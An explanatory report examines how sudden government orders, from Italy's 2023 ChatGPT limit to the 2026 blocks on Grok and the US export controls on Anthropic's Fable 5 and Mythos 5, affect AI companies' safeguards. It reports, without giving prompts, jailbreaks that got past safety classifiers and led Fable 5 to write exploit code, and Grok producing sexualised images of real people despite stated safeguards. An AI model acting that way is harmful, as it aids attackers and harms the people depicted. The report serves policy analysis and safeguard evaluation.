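# How sudden national enforcement actions change AI companies' deployment and safety practices

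## What sudden enforcement actions are and how to judge their effects

A sudden enforcement action is a binding government order that restricts an AI service immediately or within days, before any full investigation or trial. Italy issued one in March 2023 against ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the US company Anthropic, three days after their release.

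Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It warns that such capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, and recommends that developers repeat their risk assessments when significant new information appears after release. A government that wants to act on such information quickly needs some power over services already in use.

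Much of what governments do about AI does not count as sudden enforcement. When a regulator investigates for a year and then imposes a fine, the service usually keeps running during the investigation. Legislation is also excluded because it applies to every company and gives notice. For example, an Illinois law bars AI from providing mental-health treatment independently, as Scribner (2026) notes in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*.

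Voluntary commitments and informal requests do not count either, since a company can refuse them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second US developer released new models first to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 because the government had asked it to. This was still a request, although such a request may be hard to refuse two weeks after the same government has used a binding power on a competitor.

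### The instruments

Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets a national data protection authority order a **temporary limit on data processing** while it investigates. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against OpenAI. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the limit took effect when OpenAI received the decision, and that the company had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what people type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

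In a **network block**, a communications ministry or telecoms regulator tells internet providers to stop carrying traffic to the service. This needs no cooperation from the AI company, and access can end within hours. Malaysia restricted Grok within a day of Indonesia doing so. Sagun Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, says the Southeast Asian governments moved quickly partly because they had already blocked pornography and gambling sites and had the legal and technical tools ready. The method is coarse because a provider can usually block a whole site more easily than one feature.

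Governments can also order Apple and Google to **remove an app from their app stores** in one country. The companies can do this in hours or days. New users then cannot install the app, but people who already have it can often keep using it, and the website may stay available.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can impose a **licence requirement by letter**. Under its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, BIS may notify a single company that it needs a licence for a stated item because the item could reach military intelligence bodies in countries such as China or Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement can work as a ban in practice.

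Commerce does not publish these letters, and before 2026 it had used them fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. The letter to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

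A **procurement ban** stops government agencies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying or using a product. The US president can direct agencies to stop. Under a separate law, the defence secretary can exclude a supplier from national security systems as a "supply chain risk". The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026. Some agencies cut off Claude, Anthropic's family of models, the same day, while the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove it, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

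The Pentagon imposed its procurement ban after Anthropic refused to relax contractual limits on the use of Claude, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The public could still use Claude. A procurement ban is therefore a borderline case under the definition, because it restricts one large customer and puts pressure on the company through lost business.

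Finally, a judge can grant a **court injunction**, an order to do or stop doing something, before a full trial. This route is slower because somebody has to sue first. Offlimits, a Dutch centre against online sexual abuse, sued over Grok in February 2026 after concluding that regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). It won on 26 March, and the Amsterdam court set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

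An injunction can also restrict a company more broadly than the other instruments. Scribner reports that Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. The state sued on 1 June 2026 and filed the request on 28 September; Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

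### What a company can change in days

A developer can offer one model through several channels. Besides its own app and website, it can offer an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell access to their own customers. A company under an order has to close every channel the order covers, and some can take longer to reopen than others. When the US controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic promised to make Fable 5 available on its own products the next day and on the three cloud services "as quickly as possible" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

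A company cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. It may also be unable to control a model inside a customer's secure system. The federal court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it.

A safeguard is any measure that makes a deployed model harder to misuse. The quickest ones to change are those around the model:

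- blocks by country, age checks, and limits on who may use a feature. xAI's lawyers said that it restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026);
- access lists. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to its letter, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026);
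- filters that reject certain kinds of request.

A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful, takes somewhat longer. Within the 18 days of the US order, Anthropic trained and deployed an improved classifier to stop a particular jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a class of them. Tightening a classifier also blocks more harmless requests.

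Changing what the model itself has learned is slower still. The Northern District of California noted that developers cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, and on defence systems the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it. This usually takes months, so an order with a deadline in days will mostly produce changes around the model, such as filters. These changes can still matter a great deal, because a good filter may remove most of a harm that might persist after retraining.

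An order's practical reach also depends on what the company can check, so a national order can end up changing a product everywhere. The US letter concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Dutch injunction against Grok's undressing feature protects people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, argues that the injunction amounts to a worldwide ban because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live.

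### How to tell the outcomes apart

A company under an order may make a lasting improvement, comply superficially or withdraw. To tell these apart, evaluators can start with the harm the government named, though some harms are much easier to measure than others. The Garante's objections included that OpenAI gave people no privacy notice and had no age check. Anyone can see whether a notice now exists, but finding out whether children under 13 still get in takes test accounts or a survey. In the US case, Reuters (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Outsiders cannot count such users, so a tester would have to measure a proxy, such as how often known jailbreaks succeed.

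Lifting conditions, meaning what a company must do before the government withdraws an order, are a poor substitute for measuring changes in risk. Lutnick withdrew the US controls on the basis of a BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Such a decision shows that officials were satisfied, but not how much the risk fell, if at all.

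**Lasting improvement** is a measured fall in the named harm that persists after the order ends. To test for it, a tester independent of the company sends the model a fixed set of requests like those that led to the order and records the share that produce harmful results. The tester could be a regulator, a university group or a public body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department. The tester needs the share from before the order, from the day the service returns, and from about six and twelve months later. No law sets these intervals, which are long because developers replace their models often and a safeguard built for one model may not work on the next.

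The requests should include new wordings, since a company can tune a filter to the published ones. The measure should also be a rate, because total harm falls when fewer people use a service, even if it is no safer.

**Superficial compliance** is a change the regulator can see that does little to reduce the harm. The first test for it should come within days of the company's announcement, and a second about a month after the order ends, in case the company has loosened the safeguard. Outsiders can do much of this testing. In the Amsterdam case, xAI and X told the court that they had introduced technical safeguards, but Offlimits produced screenshots of sexualised images that Grok had still made from a photo of a real person. The court held that the companies had failed to show that their measures worked, as Golunova (2026) describes in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban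 on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*.

Because the court put the burden of proof on the companies, a few screenshots were enough for its purposes. Screenshots do not show how often the safeguards failed, or whether they failed less often than before. In general, one successful attempt to get past safeguards should not be enough to call a company's compliance superficial. Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and xAI argued in Amsterdam that it could not stop all abuse. Both companies benefit from a lenient standard, but every product on the market would fail a standard that allowed no failures. The effect of an enforcement action is better judged by comparing failure rates before and after it.

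**Withdrawal** means removing, delaying or geographically blocking a service or feature instead of fixing it. It is the easiest outcome to check, because a regulator, journalist or researcher with a local connection can try the feature and compare the result with other countries. While an order is in force, an unavailable service may only mean that the company is obeying, so the check should come when the order ends and again about six months later. It should include new features that the company has launched elsewhere. If the order demanded a repair and the company removed the feature, that already counts as withdrawal. For some harms, removal may be the result the government wanted.

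### Did the order cause the change?

Even when an improvement is well measured, the order may have had little to do with it. In January 2026 xAI faced blocks in three Southeast Asian countries, an urgent investigation in Britain and heavy press coverage. The European Commission also opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. xAI's lawyers later said that the company had tightened Grok's safeguards that month. The date of the change isn't enough to separate the effect of Indonesia's block from that of the Commission's investigation or the press coverage.

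A company may also have planned the change already. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, after Florida had sued and before the state asked for an injunction. The timing is equally consistent with a response to the lawsuit and an ordinary product plan. When Anthropic promised the US government more testing before release, it said its commitments partly reflected existing work, including nearly two years of collaboration on such tests. Companies and governments both have reason to claim credit for a change.

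Where a change occurs is often the most useful clue to whether an enforcement action caused it. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an Italian order, and global bad press would not explain a block in one country. The content of a change helps too. Anthropic's new classifier targeted the technique in the report that had preceded the US order, which links the classifier closely to the order. But Anthropic says it updates its classifiers as it learns of new jailbreaks, so it might have built something similar without the order, perhaps more slowly.

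Another approach is to look at competitors that received no order. If they added the same safeguard at the same time, an industry trend becomes a more likely explanation. But competitors may have heard about the order and acted to avoid one of their own. Emails and internal documents disclosed in court, where they exist, are better evidence than public statements because people wrote them before they knew how the dispute would end.

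### The orders and their dates

Where an order had no fixed term, the last column gives the condition for ending it. A district court ruled against much of the procurement ban in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld a Pentagon designation on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

| Country | Company | Date | Instrument | Days in force |
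|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | OpenAI | 30 March 2023 | Limit on data processing | No fixed term; pending the investigation |
| Indonesia | xAI | 10 January 2026 | Network block | No fixed term; until better safeguards |
| Malaysia | xAI | By 11 January 2026 | Network block | No fixed term; until better safeguards |
| Philippines | xAI | 15 January 2026 | Network block | No fixed term; until better safeguards |
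| United States | Anthropic | 27 February 2026 | Procurement ban | Partly in force on 25 September 2026 |
| Netherlands | xAI and X | 26 March 2026 | Court injunction | No fixed term; feature barred while it can produce illegal images |
| United States | Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | Licence requirement by letter | 18 (14 for approved users of Mythos 5) |

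## Four views of what sudden enforcement does

People who argue about these orders mostly take one of four positions, though some hold two at once. Officials who issued the orders say they secured fixes that talks had not. Sceptics answer that a company working to a deadline makes whatever changes the regulator can see. Many security professionals and some free-market think tanks believe that shutdowns do more harm than good. Others, including the chief executive of Anthropic, want governments to be able to stop an unsafe model, but only under a statute with standards and a right of appeal. Several of the most vocal people in the debate have issued or received an order themselves.

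### Orders get fixes that talks do not

A company can delay acting on a regulator's requests when no enforcement accompanies them. Sagun Trajano recounts that Malaysia's communications regulator had warned X about Grok, whose safeguards relied largely on users reporting images after they were made. The regulator restricted access after documenting repeated misuse. The Malaysian and Indonesian authorities both presented their blocks as temporary and corrective, to be lifted once xAI and X complied with local law and had stronger preventive safeguards. Sagun Trajano concludes that a government facing a clearly identified harm can act without waiting for a comprehensive AI law.

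Italy's Garante set out its terms in more detail. In a notice of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), it gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet demands on transparency, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for training its models on personal data. It would lift the limit only if OpenAI complied. On 28 April it announced that the company had done enough, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). Its statement, reproduced by The Decoder (2023), acknowledged "steps forward" and said that the investigation would continue. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI had also applied the changes across Europe. Defenders of such orders see this as a strong result, since one national authority obtained Europe-wide changes in about four weeks.

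The Garante does not present sudden orders as its preferred method. Guido Scorza, a Garante member, discussed a later order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in an interview that Italpress reported. The authority had first asked the companies behind it for information and given them 20 days to reply. Two of them answered that they had no plans to be present in Italy and did not recognise the authority's jurisdiction. Scorza said that this left no option but to order them to stop, and that he hoped such orders would not become standard procedure.

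US officials gave a similar account of June 2026. David Sacks, a former White House "AI czar" who now co-chairs the president's panel of science and technology advisers, posted the administration's version on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating the public model from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. Sacks added that the government wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

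Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter ending the controls that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments, according to a DW report based on a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models and safeguards, share information about jailbreaks and misuse, and set aside resources for joint research, according to Fox Business.

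Officials also expect an enforcement order to influence companies that never receive one. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release, but sharing is voluntary. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread, S&P Global reported.

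One argument for acting quickly applies however a company behaves in talks. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Hoefer, a lobbyist who specialises in AI, thinks critics dismiss this argument too easily, but does not conclude that the June order was right.

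Accounts differ on whether talks had failed in the American case. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and a commentator at Lawfare also thought the company had brushed the government off. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. By that account, officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. If that is right, there had been hardly any negotiation before the order, so the order can't be said to have succeeded where negotiation failed.

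President Trump's comments are consistent with either explanation. A week after the order, he said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that Amodei had responded quickly because of the "tremendous liability", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

### Companies supply what the regulator can see

An order ends when officials are satisfied, and officials in a hurry can check only some things, such as a privacy notice, an age screen or the prompt that alarmed them. A company that wants its service restored will work on those first, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

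A regulator that demands something no company knows how to do well will probably get a poor version of it. Age checks illustrate this. The Garante issued a similar order against TikTok in early 2021 and withdrew it only after the company undertook to strengthen its age checks. Two years later, in April 2023, the Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2023) reported that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to verify minors' ages online.

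Several of the changes that OpenAI made for the Garante were also easy to see, including an online form for opting out of data processing, a longer privacy policy that people could read before signing up, and a "welcome back" page with links to the new documents. Defenders of the Italian order can reasonably reply that these changes were not just superficial. The Garante had complained that OpenAI gave people too little information, so publishing more information fixed at least that part of the problem.

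With Grok, the harm was in the pictures instead. Offlimits is the clearest example of a campaigner making this complaint about an AI company, because its screenshots undercut the assurances that xAI and X gave the Amsterdam court.

Amodei makes a related argument in the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, though about legislation rather than emergency orders. The essay describes Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself. Amodei says that under a fixed list of requirements, items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. The conditions for lifting an emergency order are also a fixed list, and officials usually write them faster than a company writes its own policies. Arbitrary enforcement may make matters worse. The R Street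 Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that regulatory regimes that look arbitrary "invite gaming" and selective compliance.

For frontier models, sceptics worry that a company will block one prompt and leave the rest of the problem unfixed. Anthropic's statement of 12 June gave them some support by saying that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If so, fixing the one that officials have seen may leave the overall risk much the same. Lutnick's public announcement did not explain what had satisfied the government, though his letter listed commitments by Anthropic. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

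But the new safeguards on Fable 5 seem to block more than a single prompt. Anthropic said that they would block more cybersecurity tasks in general, and that some routine coding and debugging would temporarily go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Users noticed the change, so it was more than cosmetic. The safeguards might still fail to stop a skilled attacker, which only testing can determine.

Each of these critics made part of the argument about one product or one kind of rule, and none set out a general theory of enforcement. The view therefore rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurements, though the incentives are real.

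### Shutdowns do more harm than good

On 14 June 2026, two days after the US order, a group of security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift it. The letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", was addressed to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led the group. SC Media counted 126 signatories soon afterwards, including at least 26 current and former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. The signatories included Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer.

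The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, but "not uniquely good". The reported jailbreak had only unlocked secure code review, which the signatories did not regard as an offensive capability. They said similar help was available from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An attacker who lost Fable 5 could switch to one of these. Defenders could switch too, but they would lose one of the best tools for finding and repairing flaws before attackers find them. The letter also said that downloadable Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, so any delay to attackers would be short.

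The signatories asked for rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with restrictions limited to what public safety requires.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had more evidence than most other signatories of the letter because Anthropic had privately shown her the research paper on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. Defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it and write a test to confirm the fix. Training or filtering that ability away would make the model worse at defence, she says, and would not stop attackers who use foreign or downloadable models. Her reading of the paper deserves weight, although Anthropic chose whom to show it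 to.

Moussouris also draws on two earlier export controls that, as she tells it, mainly weakened the side that imposed them. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use technology, restricted "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it covered sharing information about vulnerabilities during a live attack. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and browsers shipped with weak encryption that criminals could exploit.

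Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, from July, argues that the harm continued after the models came back because the new filters catch routine debugging, which is much of defenders' daily work. Large organisations may qualify for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, but most organisations that need help never will. It adds that every US developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters so that the government does not single it out.

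The R Street Institute's objections are more about whether export controls can work on a chatbot. Inspectors can track physical goods by serial number and visit the warehouse, but a cloud service has to rely on an account form and an internet address, and a user can disguise the address with a virtual private network (VPN). An American could also pass the model's answers to anyone abroad. The institute expects the larger damage to be in foreign policy. Other countries have now seen the US government cut off an American model without giving public reasons, and they may build their own or buy elsewhere.

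Ordinary users come up less often in the American debate. LeggeZero, an Italian newsletter on AI and law, argues in *Chi può spegnere l'IA?* ("Who can switch off AI?") that limiting AI for everyone most hurts people without alternatives, such as disabled people who rely on voice assistants and small firms that cannot afford their own systems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that each day without Fable damaged American productivity, cyber defence and the world's trust in American AI. Sagun Trajano, though largely sympathetic to the Grok blocks, warns that bans by single countries could push harmful content into less regulated places or teach users to get round the bans.

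The open letter also drew criticism from people who did not obviously support the order. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the controls, complained that some signatories who had earlier described Mythos as a threat were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said that the letter contradicted itself and noted that most defenders could not get Mythos anyway. His point about access weakens the case for restoring Mythos more than the case for restoring Fable 5, which had been open to the public.

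According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories wrote that AI had been producing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". They meant that Fable 5 was nothing special, but an official could accept the same claim and conclude that the government should restrict several models instead of none.

### Governments need the power, but under a statute

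Amodei published his essay on 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5's release and two days before the Commerce Department's letter, so he did not invent his position as a defence against the order. He argues that the government should have the power to "block or deter deployment" of a model that poses unacceptable risks, after a third-party assessment. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft.

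Amodei proposes a narrow power that covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate those dangers. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic (2026) suggests enforcement through the courts in the framework it published alongside the essay. This power would not have covered the Italian order on privacy or the Southeast Asian blocks over sexual images, so his proposal answers only part of the question those cases raise.

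Amodei says he did not ask for this earlier because, in 2023 and 2024, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and detailed rules could easily have missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that proved very good at finding software flaws, changed the situation by making the cyber risk concrete.

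On the night it took the models offline, Anthropic repeated its support for a blocking power. It said the process should be statutory and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order met none of these standards.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein reached a similar conclusion from outside the company in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He considers the government's legal authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless". He argues that Congress has to provide standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off as national-security assets.

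Kevin Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that under such a process companies should know which rules apply to them early enough to adjust. He also argues that officials should act only where they have clear authority and should treat like cases alike. In his view, the June order fell short on every count. For example, the public learned of the order from Anthropic, and other laboratories whose models had advanced cyber abilities received no such letter.

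Hoefer is more concerned with the standard itself. A government can ask whether a model lets an adversary do materially more than existing models allow, or only whether the model has a dangerous ability. The availability of similar help from GPT-5.5 is important only under the first test. The second is much easier to apply because officials need not know what every other model can do. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards it unless somebody makes a deliberate choice. CAISI already tests frontier models, but the government has published no rule linking CAISI's findings to particular restrictions.

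Some members of Congress agree that the method was wrong. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be warranted, and called for a statutory framework for testing and approving the models. Representative Gregory Meeks objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. At the same hearing, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". On that view, an occasional order is less of a burden than a statute, because it applies to one company and a statute would cover every large developer.

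Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is a separate obstacle. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the proposals would prompt new accusations that the company wants strict rules to protect its lead. Sacks has said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues and paperwork. Kahn replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026) that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation.

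The practical weakness of this position is that legislation is slow. Amodei himself says that Congress can take several years to act and that AI can change beyond recognition in the meantime. Until a statute passes, officials who find a dangerous model must use their existing powers or leave it running.

### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about values, but many are about facts that somebody could check:

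- Does the risk named in the order fall? Sacks and the Garante expect that it will. The open letter's signatories doubt that it can fall much while other models offer the same help.
- Do the changes last? A company may loosen a filter or drop a notice once officials have moved on. It may also keep them because removing them would invite another order.
- Do new safeguards survive outside testing? Sceptics expect them to hold against the examples in the regulator's file and fail against new ones.
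- Do companies leave? DeepSeek's operators told the Garante that it had no authority over them. A company with staff and customers in the country has more to lose by refusing.
- What do users lose, and for how long? The answer depends partly on how easily they can switch to another service or get round a block, and on whether that service is any safer.
- Do rival laboratories change course? Kessler thinks that fear of an order will make them cooperate with the government. Moussouris thinks that the same fear will make them block legitimate work.
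- Can the public trust officials with the power? Amodei and Rozenshtein both want a blocking power with legal limits. R Street fears that any future administration could turn the existing one against whichever company it finds inconvenient.

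## Whether an order reduces the risk it names: the US order against Anthropic, June 2026

When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, officials feared that hostile users would bypass the safeguards on a public model and use its hacking abilities. They lifted the restriction 18 days later. Whether the risk fell during those 18 days depends partly on how strong the safeguards already were. Anthropic had published a lot about them at launch.

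### The launch on 9 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different levels of protection. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. It offered Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software and infrastructure. Safety classifiers checked requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. This happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data.

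The classifiers had to block many dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic described Fable as similar in ability to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had judged in April to be unsafe for general release.

Anthropic had invited outsiders to attack the safeguards before launch. SC Media reported the results from the model's system card, the technical document a developer publishes with a new model. In a public bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked on single, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first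 round of testing.

Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. It expected some jailbreaks to succeed, and aimed to make the serious ones take enough time and effort that it could catch them.

### Amazon's report

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, one of its cloud suppliers and a member of Glasswing. GeekWire reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more. In the days after the launch, Amazon's researchers found prompts that led Fable 5 to give information useful for a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

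By their account, the finding reached the government partly by chance. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of other laboratories' frontier models were also a concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

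Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic controlled Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the model, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the administration suspected one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked it to. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

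According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos itself. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the jailbreak. If leaks of Mythos were the main worry, better filters on Fable 5 would not help, because Mythos users do not go through those filters.

### The order of 12 June

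The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of the hours before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's account starts with the 90-minute demand, which a source at the company said came at 1 pm.

In both versions, officials made a request and Anthropic kept the models running. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials would also have accepted a fix, but Anthropic could hardly have produced a thorough one in an afternoon, since the classifier it eventually built was ready only by the end of the month. In practice, the company could pull the models, tighten its existing filters as a stopgap, or argue, and it chose to argue.

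Lutnick's letter arrived soon after 5 pm. Anthropic needed government permission before it gave either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Under the "deemed export" standard, giving access to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so the restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. By 10 pm Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on.

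### Two accounts of the bypass

The administration's view was that the bypass broke the barrier that made Fable 5 fit for public use. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and that Anthropic had put keeping its consumer model online ahead of safety. He called this inconsistent for a company that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". On this account, the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. An official said other developers had received no letter because their models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Politico's reporting, cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week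 government standoff* (Bove, 2026), supports the claim that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 down voluntarily.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak and that the letter contained no specifics. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without a bypass, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and warned that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Company officials told the administration that the technique did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the launch and that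 the government had not objected.

On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had gone beyond finding a flaw and had written code showing how to exploit it, a fact omitted from the statement of 12 June. In Anthropic's tests of other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

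Outsiders who commented mostly agreed that the technique gave attackers little help. Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan about a demonstration that week in which a weaker Claude model had helped to "completely ransomware a machine".

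Anthropic has the better evidence on what the technique produced. It ran the comparison itself, but Amazon and the government took part in the review and could have contradicted its account. The officials quoted in the press offered no technical detail to counter it.

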